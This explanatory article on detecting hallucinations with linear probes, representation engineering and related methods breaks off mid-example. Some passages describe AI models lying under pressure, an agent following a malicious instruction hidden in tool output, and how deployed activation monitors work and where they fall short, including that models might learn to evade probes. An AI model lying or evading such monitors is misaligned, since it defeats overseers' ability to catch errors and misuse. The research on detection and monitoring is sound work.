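# Representation engineering and concept bottleneck probes, compared with linear truthfulness probes for detecting hallucinations

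## What hidden states, concept directions and hallucinations are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can write false claims as fluently as true ones, so it is hard to tell them apart by style. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry some information about whether the text is true. Linear truthfulness probes, representation engineering and concept bottleneck probes are three ways to read that information. Some of these methods also change what the model writes by editing its activations while it runs.

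### From a sentence to a hidden state

A hidden state is the vector (a list of numbers) that a language model has for one token at one layer. To process the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the model splits it into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

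Attention is the only part of a layer that copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. In models that generate text from left to right, it copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Canberra" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "is the capital of Australia" or "is the capital of Brazil", so a detector that reads the hidden state there can't distinguish the two claims. The whole claim is available at the last token.

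A sentence of eight tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 256 hidden states to choose from. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) by default uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin its answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) asks the model whether each medical answer is correct, yes or no, and reads the last token of that question at every second layer. The exact choice of layer mattered little in these tests, where a median of eight layers did about as well as the best one.

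### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A direction is also a list of numbers, with as many entries as the hidden state. To score a hidden state against a direction, we take their dot product by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose hidden states had only three entries and the direction for truth were (1, −1, 2). The numbers below are invented.

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia", hidden state (2, 1, 3): 2 − 1 + 6 = 7
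- "Sydney is the capital of Australia", hidden state (2, 3, 1): 2 − 3 + 2 = 1
- "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", hidden state (5, 4, 3): 5 − 4 + 6 = 7

A cut-off score of 4 separates the true statements from the false one. The statements about water and Canberra have quite different vectors, as expected for different subjects, but they get the same score because the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to the direction.

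The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that real models store concepts this way. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the hypothesis is that a high-level property corresponds at least approximately to a single direction, and that the dot product changes steadily with the presence of the property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders, many of which the model sets at once for any input.

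How well the hypothesis holds seems to vary with the concept. It holds fairly well for correct and incorrect medical answers, where Mishra and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they replaced their linear classifier with a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality and concluded that a single direction is a poor approximation for some of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes show only correlations. Even a direction that perfectly separates true from false may track something that happens to accompany truth in the training examples, such as familiar wording, and the model may not use it.

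### False, hallucinated, dishonest or unsure

If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney", the answer is false because the capital is Canberra, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different senses. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models began to answer questions without a source, it came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world. These senses can conflict. If a source passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is true but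 contradicts the source. Liu and colleagues propose that every test state which world counts as the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. *HalluLens* (2025) instead measures one kind of hallucination against the training data, and does not count a fact that has gone out of date since training.

Experimenters often use a cruder definition of hallucination. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts any answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer. The broad definition is more useful for comparing detectors. It covers output that is false or unsupported by the given source, whether or not the model represents it as false.

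Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. What a model believes is contested, but for practical purposes they define a belief as what the model says consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. They ask neutrally three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree. Under this definition, a lie can be accidentally true if the speaker's belief is mistaken. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) excludes that case because it treats lies as a subset of untruths and requires the speaker to know the correct answer.

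An unsure answer is one to which the model assigned low confidence, and it may well be right. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. Low confidence is often a sign of hallucination, but models also hallucinate with high confidence. Simhi and colleagues took questions that three models of seven to nine billion parameters answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until some answers went wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, so a detector based on uncertainty would miss them.

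### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, and much of the later argument about detectors depends on this distinction. A truthful model avoids asserting what is false, whereas an honest model asserts what it believes is true, even if that belief is wrong. The model's belief and its answer can each be true or false, which gives four cases.

| Model's belief | Model's answer | True? | Honest? |
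|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no |

If a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney and says so, it has made an honest mistake, which Zou and colleagues call a capability failure. Even a perfect honesty detector would not flag this answer. If the model instead said "Canberra" in order to mislead, a perfect truth detector would not flag the lie, because the answer is correct.

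Ren and colleagues also found that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A benchmark that tests only factual accuracy would have shown only the improvement.

Any method that reads hidden states can also miss errors that the model has learned as facts. If the model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, its hidden states may well represent that false sentence as true. A direction that tracks what the model represents as true will then fail on such errors, even if researchers fitted it to factual labels and named it after truthfulness. It can still detect them if the hidden state contains some other sign of error, such as traces of a guess. Experiments would have to show how often this happens.

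### How to read an AUROC, and what it leaves out

Most detectors return a score, and researchers mostly grade them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a false answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one false and one true answer, in which the detector gives the false answer the higher suspicion score. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

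AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, uses it as the primary metric. In practice, however, a detector needs a threshold, usually a strict one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well internal states separate, but notes that a lie detector in real use would need tight limits on false alarms.

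A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no false answers when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a detector might score 100 true answers and 10 false ones, ranking ten of the true answers highest, then all the false ones, then the other 90 true answers. Every false answer outscores 90 of the 100 true ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But if false alarms are limited to 5% of true answers, the threshold has to sit among the ten true answers at the top, and the detector catches none of the false ones.

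Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a similar real case. A monitor read an AI agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the 5% limit applies to tasks of ten attempts each. The 38 cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. On two other datasets, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the same false-alarm limit, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that a monitor will be useful as an alarm.

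The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of sentences checked. If each of ten sentences in a correct answer has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 25 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector that catches 80% of them and flags 10% of the sound answers raises 20 correct alarms and about 98 false ones. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned where hallucinations were common had an F1 score of 0.06 on the commonsense set. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, and its maximum is 1. The commonsense set had only five hallucinations among 200 answers, so the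 score is imprecise, but a drop is expected when hallucinations are much rarer.

### Baselines and the three families

A score means little without a baseline, which is a simpler method tested on the same data. The choice of baseline also affects how good the new method looks. Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with three methods that use only the model's output. The probe beat two of them, the spread of the model's token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC. It only matched the third, which asks the model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

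Another useful baseline classifies the text alone, without using the model's internals. *PARALLAX* (2026) does this with text embeddings, vectors that summarise what a passage is about. On two popular test sets, a detector that used internal states scored above 0.85 but still below the text baseline. This can happen because a hidden state is a fixed function of the text the model has read. As Gao points out, it therefore cannot contain information about the label that the full text lacks, and at best makes that information easier to extract.

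All three families of methods start with a concept that people have chosen and search the network for it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this approach with taking a network apart to find out what its pieces do.

Researchers build a linear truthfulness probe by collecting hidden states for statements labelled true or false and fitting a weight to each number in the hidden state, usually by logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification. The probe then scores a new statement by taking the weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state.

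Zou and colleagues named representation engineering, an approach to finding directions in a model's activations that represent high-level concepts such as honesty. Researchers typically find these directions by comparing activations under contrasting prompts, a procedure called Linear Artificial Tomography. They use the directions both to read the model's state and to change its behaviour.

A concept bottleneck probe uses the hidden state to score several named concepts, such as whether the answer contradicts its source, and then uses only those scores to predict whether the answer is hallucinated. The term is not yet settled, and few studies compare such a probe directly with representation engineering or linear truthfulness probes.

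## Linear truthfulness probes

A linear truthfulness probe takes a hidden state and returns an estimated probability that a statement is true. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, and b is a single number called the bias. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the invented example about Australia's capital, w was (1, −1, 2) and the cut-off was 4, which is the same as setting b to −4. The sentence about Canberra then gets σ(7 − 4) = 0.95 and the sentence about Sydney gets σ(1 − 4) = 0.05.

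### Fitting a probe

Researchers start with text they can label as true or false. They may write the statements themselves, often in pairs like the two about Australia, which takes little work because the writer knows which one is true. They may also have the model answer questions and then check each answer. This takes more work, but the errors are ones the model actually makes.

The model processes each text once, and the researchers save the hidden state from one layer at one token, usually the last token for short statements. They choose the layer mostly by trial and error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a layer from the middle of Google's model, while other groups used one near the top. *LUMOS* (2026) compares layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples. Using the same examples to pick the layer and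 report the score makes the score too high, because some layers do well by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), which fits probes to a model's decisions about when to intervene, avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data.

The next step is to find the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the n training examples, and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part, called the cross-entropy, is large when the probe is confidently wrong. A true statement that gets a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one that gets 0.05 adds about 3. The second part is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

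This penalty on large weights matters because hidden states have many dimensions and datasets are often small. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe for politically sensitive prompts that had 48 examples and, in one model, 4,096 weights. With that many weights, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 48 hidden states, however they are labeled. Without the penalty, the fit would never converge, because once the classes are separated, doubling w and b always lowers the cross-entropy. The penalty stops this growth, but it can't make the direction meaningful. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that the direction is meaningful, and the probe needs to be tested on examples not used in the fit.

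Some further controls take little extra work. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* fits the same classifier to unrelated topic pairs, such as food and technology, to test whether they separate equally well. *Why2Speak* repeats the fit with shuffled labels, which should reduce the score on new examples to chance, and also trains a text-only baseline on word frequencies.

A probe also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the probabilities are accurate and false alarms and missed detections are equally harmful, which is rarely so. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. False alarms on ordinary traffic got the largest weight because real attacks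 are very rare.

### The mean-difference direction

There is a simpler way to get w, which is to average the hidden states of each class and subtract:

w = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The cut-off can be set halfway between the scores of the two averages. Finding this direction requires the same labels as logistic regression, but not repeatedly adjusting weights or choosing λ. This saves little compute, because most of the compute in either method goes to running the language model over the training texts.

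The mean difference captures anything that differs on average between the two groups, so the groups need to match in everything but truth. In the Australian example, the true statements have the hidden states (2, 1, 3) and (5, 4, 3), which average to (3.5, 2.5, 3). The one false statement has (2, 3, 1). The difference is (1.5, −0.5, 2), which gives the Canberra sentence a score of 8.5 and the sentence about boiling water a score of 11.5, although both are true. Only the true group contained a statement about physics, so part of the direction represents the topic. Logistic regression has the same weakness because it also uses any feature that predicts the label.

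The mean difference ignores how much each entry of the hidden state varies for unrelated reasons, although researchers can correct for this. Logistic regression accounts for this variation, but with few examples it may fit chance patterns in the sample. As the penalty strength λ grows, the logistic direction turns towards the mean difference, so a strongly penalised logistic probe and a mean-difference probe should behave similarly.

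### From consistency without labels to a truth subspace

Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, appeared in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes-or-no question they write two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". A linear probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. The loss for the pair is

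(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and the fit minimises its average over all pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. On its own this term would allow the useless answer of 0.5 for everything, which the second term prevents by requiring one of the two to be close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while with both at 0.5 it is 0.25.

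A direction that only detects the word "Yes" would also satisfy this loss. To prevent that, Burns and colleagues first subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after this step may not be knowledge. Suppose every prompt also mentions a bystander's answer. Agreement with the bystander flips between "Yes" and "No" just as truth does, so it fits the loss equally well. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so a few labelled examples or other outside information are needed to settle that.

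Azaria and Mitchell (2023) returned to training on labelled statements. Their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) gives the details of the original experiment. Azaria and Mitchell used two models of about seven billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers, ranging from the 16th to the 32nd, which is the last. They trained on statements from five topics and tested on a sixth, which guards against a classifier that succeeds by recognising particular subjects.

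Later papers still use SAPLMA as a baseline. *LUMOS* adapts it to multiple-choice questions by appending each of the four options to the question, scoring the final token of each resulting text, and choosing the option with the highest score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also reimplements it, tries six layers and reports the best. To test reworded statements, it uses the layer that worked best on the original statements, so the rewordings can't influence the choice of layer.

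Later in 2023, two groups used linear probes to locate truth more precisely. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. They fitted a separate logistic probe to the output of each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did little better than guessing, but some did much better, and Li and colleagues used the best heads to decide where to edit the model's activations.

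For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, clearly true or false statements about topics such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions and statements joined with "and" or "or". They also included texts that varied in likelihood rather than truth, because language models mainly predict likely text and a "truth" direction might really be a likelihood direction. Logistic and mean-difference probes trained on one set also worked on some of the other sets, which is better evidence for a shared truth direction than a high score on one set.

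Negation turned out to be a particular difficulty. Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), note that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements. They proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, meaning that it takes two directions to describe it. In simplified form, the hidden state of a statement is

h ≈ m + t·g + t·s·q

where m is an average for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g stands for truth in general. The direction q also depends on truth, but it reverses when the statement contains a "not".

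This explains how a probe can do very well on one dataset and fail on the next. For affirmative statements, the true average minus the false average is 2(g + q), so a mean-difference probe trained on them alone points along g + q. For negated statements the corresponding gap is 2(g − q). The probe's score for a true negated statement exceeds its score for a false one by an amount proportional to

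(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

If g and q are equally long, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If q is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes the problem, because q cancels in the average and leaves g. A single linear probe for truth can therefore work under the two-dimensional account, but whether it does depends on the mix of training statements. Other kinds of rewording may cause similar problems, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* concludes that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

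### Probes that predict disagreement

Labeling an answer as correct requires knowing the correct answer. Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer changes when it answers the same question several times. Researchers can compute semantic entropy from the model alone.

To compute it, one samples N answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model judges. In the simplest version, the probability p(C) of a group is the share of the N answers that fall into it, and the semantic entropy is

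H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

summed over the groups. If ten answers about Australia's capital consist of five that mean Canberra, three Sydney and two Melbourne, H is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. With eight for Canberra and two for Sydney it is 0.50, and if all ten agree it is zero. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer, so differences in wording do not raise the score.

The measure takes a lot of computation. The version in *OpenHalDet* needs the sampled answers, the model's likelihood for each, and the second model to group the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a Bayesian estimate to reduce the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average, but its method still requires extra answers. A semantic entropy probe needs the samples only during training. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), Kossen and colleagues divided the entropy values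 into "high" and "low" and trained a probe to predict the label from the hidden states of a single answer.

Such a probe predicts whether a model's answers disagree, not whether they are wrong, so even a perfect one would miss confident errors like those that Simhi and colleagues found. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero. The probe can also flag correct answers. A model asked to name any Australian city may answer Perth, then Hobart, then Darwin, which gives high entropy although every answer is correct.

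Kossen and colleagues report that semantic entropy probes generalise better to new tasks than probes trained directly on correctness. A plausible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model and may look similar from task to task, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. In their comparison on Llama-2-7B, semantic entropy probes still performed worse than sampling methods that used ten times as much compute. The probes are probably most useful where correctness labels are scarce and most errors come from guessing.

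### Hallucinated entities in long answers

The experiments so far mostly cover single statements or short answers. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, a few of them false, so one label for the whole text is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes that score every token as the model writes. The probes target entities, such as names, dates and citations, because it is clear which tokens make up an entity. A detector may have to wait until the end of the sentence to judge a whole claim.

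The training text was generated from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, and from an extension with ten times as many. The extension covers specialised topics, famous people, requests for references and landmark court cases. Each prompt also asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to invent some.

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B described the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California*. The search confirmed the citation but found that the shooting behind the case took place on 2 August 2009, not on 13 April 2010 as Llama had written. Llama also identified the defendant's phone as a BlackBerry Curve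 8330. The sources mentioned a phone but not that model, so this also counted as a hallucination.

These labels contain a fair number of errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 729 of them (81%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. The test labels come from the same procedure, so a probe could in principle score higher by predicting what Claude fails to find on the web, including true but obscure facts.

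The probe has the standard form, p = σ(w · h + b), and is applied to each token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Here p is the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity, so high scores mean "false" rather than "true". In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, and training every token towards "hallucinated" would weaken the signal. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses. One compares each token's score with its label, and the other compares only the highest score within an entity with that entity's label. Training starts with the first and shifts gradually to the second. Tokens inside entities have ten times the weight of the far more numerous tokens outside them. At detection time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

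A stronger variant also adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states and can change what the model writes, so this variant is not strictly a probe. Training for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, used about 25,000 labelled answers from five models.

The baselines measure uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens were under the model, token entropy measures how widely the model's probability was spread over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy is the method described above, adapted to long text. The table gives AUROC. HealthBench consists of medical prompts that were not used in training. TriviaQA has short factual questions, and MATH has mathematics problems, where each solution's score is the highest score among its tokens.

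| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
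| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe clearly beats every uncertainty measure on long text, but on short questions the result depends on the model. For the 8B model, plain token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was marginally ahead on MATH. The linear probe's advantage over simple baselines therefore seems to lie mainly in long answers, at least for the smaller model. The MATH scores also suggest that the probe learned more than what is hard to look up. The training labels concern entities that Claude could check on the web, and a mathematical solution has hardly any, so a probe that detected only hard-to-find entities should not reach 0.85.

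It is less clear whose errors these probes detect. When Obeso and colleagues ran the LoRA versions on text written by other models, AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A probe that can judge another model's text almost as well can't depend much on internal signs that the writing model was guessing. It may depend instead on what the reading model knows about the subject, or on how invented details tend to be written. The probes had more trouble with text from larger models, which fits the first explanation because that text may contain correct facts that the smaller reading model lacks.

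The LoRA adapters raised scores by about 0.04 on long text, but unlike a plain linear probe, they change the model's output. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a constraint lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, from 70.9% to 63.4%. A judge model chose the altered model's answers over the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities restored MMLU accuracy to 71.2% and kept the AUROC at 0.89.

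At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probes caught 59% and 65% of hallucinated entities on LongFact, and the LoRA versions 68% and 72%. An answer with fifty correct entities would produce about five false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use. They also point out that many errors wrongly connect real things, such as crediting a real discovery to a real scientist who did not make it, which leaves no invented entity to find.

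### Probes in deployed systems

By 2026, large AI developers were running activation probes in their own systems, mainly to screen for misuse and for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. The probes they have described target dangerous requests or actions, not false statements.

Linear probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. The model already computes its hidden states, so a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers adds 4,096 multiplications per token, while running a second model with eight billion parameters adds roughly eight billion. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Their work informed probes now used in public versions of Gemini to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. The published tests cover only the user's input,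 not the model's reply.

A plain linear probe that averaged w · h over all tokens of the prompt was not good enough for detecting attacks. After training on short prompts, it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks within very long prompts, because one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code hardly changes the average. The design selected for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the linear probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. A combined system that used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other 8% did better than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A long answer with one invented name poses much the same problem as a long prompt with one attack, which is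 a good reason to score hallucinations by token or entity rather than by an average over the text.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system that also starts with a linear probe, which screens every exchange for harmful content, mainly related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate language model. The probe has the form σ(w · h + b), where h can be the concatenated hidden states of several layers. During training, they average the probe's score over a sliding window of tokens so that a single odd token can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

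Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the full system adds roughly 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in what they call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system runs on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The rate is good evidence of how often false alarms occur at scale, but weak evidence of how users would respond to the refusals. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which reviews both papers, notes that neither addresses models that learn during training to evade the probe.

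OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring of its own models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI set these probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms, and an AI reviewer then examines what they flag. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag also gets further review, in case the probes missed something. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

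## How representation engineering reads a concept

In representation engineering, researchers give a model prompts that name a concept, then look for the direction along which the resulting hidden states differ most. For linear truthfulness probes, they use labelled statements instead.

### The top-down approach

Zou and colleagues call their approach "top-down", an idea they borrow from cognitive neuroscience. One school in that field explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, and another by patterns of activity across whole populations of them. Researchers who trace circuits in neural networks follow the first school. They look for small groups of connected parts, such as neurons or attention heads, that together carry out a task. To explain how a model completes "The capital of Australia is", they would try to find the parts that recognise the country, retrieve the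 city and copy it to the last token. Representation engineering follows the second school. It compares whole hidden states for true and false completions, and can find a usable direction without anyone knowing which parts produced it.

Zou and colleagues study representations rather than circuits because tracing circuits takes a lot of manual effort and because they doubt that circuits could ever explain a network completely. They base this doubt on the fact that some networks still work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers. That evidence is not decisive, since a network with redundant circuits could also survive the loss of a layer. They see a place for both kinds of research, just as there is a place for both biology and chemistry.

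The approach depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that the evidence is much stronger for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, than for a strong one, in which all of them are. The weak version is enough for reading truthfulness if truthfulness is one of those concepts, but researchers have to check this for each new concept.

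### Prompts for concepts and for functions

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), from Zou and colleagues, has three steps: writing prompts, collecting hidden states, and fitting a direction to them. The prompts depend on whether the target is a concept, such as truthfulness, or a function, meaning something the model does, such as lying.

For a concept, the prompt asks the model to assess a text. The truthfulness prompt begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". One prompt might contain the answer "Canberra" and another "Sydney". The researchers only need the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, where it would have to give a verdict, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

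When Zou and colleagues gave a model pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios without the surrounding prompt, the resulting direction was much less accurate at telling them apart. Presumably the model represents many things about a scenario, and the prompt makes the relevant one more prominent.

To read a function such as honesty, representation engineering puts the same text after two opposite instructions. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person. Both prompts are followed by the same statement, written as the model's reply, so the two hidden states at any given word of the reply differ only because of the instruction.

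### Which hidden states to collect

For a concept c, Zou and colleagues write the set of collected hidden states as

A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(s_i))[−1] : s_i ∈ S }

Here S is the set of texts, T_c(s_i) is the prompt for concept c with the text s_i filled in, and Rep returns the hidden states of model M for that prompt. The index −1 selects the last token. The researchers do this separately at each layer.

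A function can show itself anywhere in a reply, so they collect a hidden state at every token of it:

A_f^± = { Rep(M, T_f^±(q_i, a_i^k))[−1] : (q_i, a_i) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |a_i| }

The plus sign marks the instruction to perform the function, and the minus sign marks the contrasting instruction. The instruction is q_i, the reply is a_i, and a_i^k is the first k tokens of the reply. A reply of six tokens therefore gives six hidden states under each instruction.

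Representation engineering reads a concept from the last token by default, but it can also use the word for the concept, such as "truthfulness" in the unfinished sentence at the end of the prompt. That word comes after the answer, so its hidden state can contain information about the answer.

### Finding the direction

The last step usually relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction is the first principal component. Zou and colleagues arrange the hidden states in pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and scale the differences to a common size. The first principal component of these differences is the reading vector v. To score a new text x, they take the dot product

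score(x) = Rep(M, x) · v

This is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, without the bias or the sigmoid. The two methods differ in how they find the weights, though not always, since Bartoszcze and colleagues describe LAT as using either PCA or a supervised linear probe in this step.

Subtracting within pairs removes whatever the two texts have in common. If both prompts ask about Australia's capital, most of what the hidden states represent about Australia should cancel. But standard PCA first subtracts the average of these difference vectors, which can remove the concept itself.

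Suppose that hidden states have two entries, and that the honest state minus the dishonest state gives these four differences:

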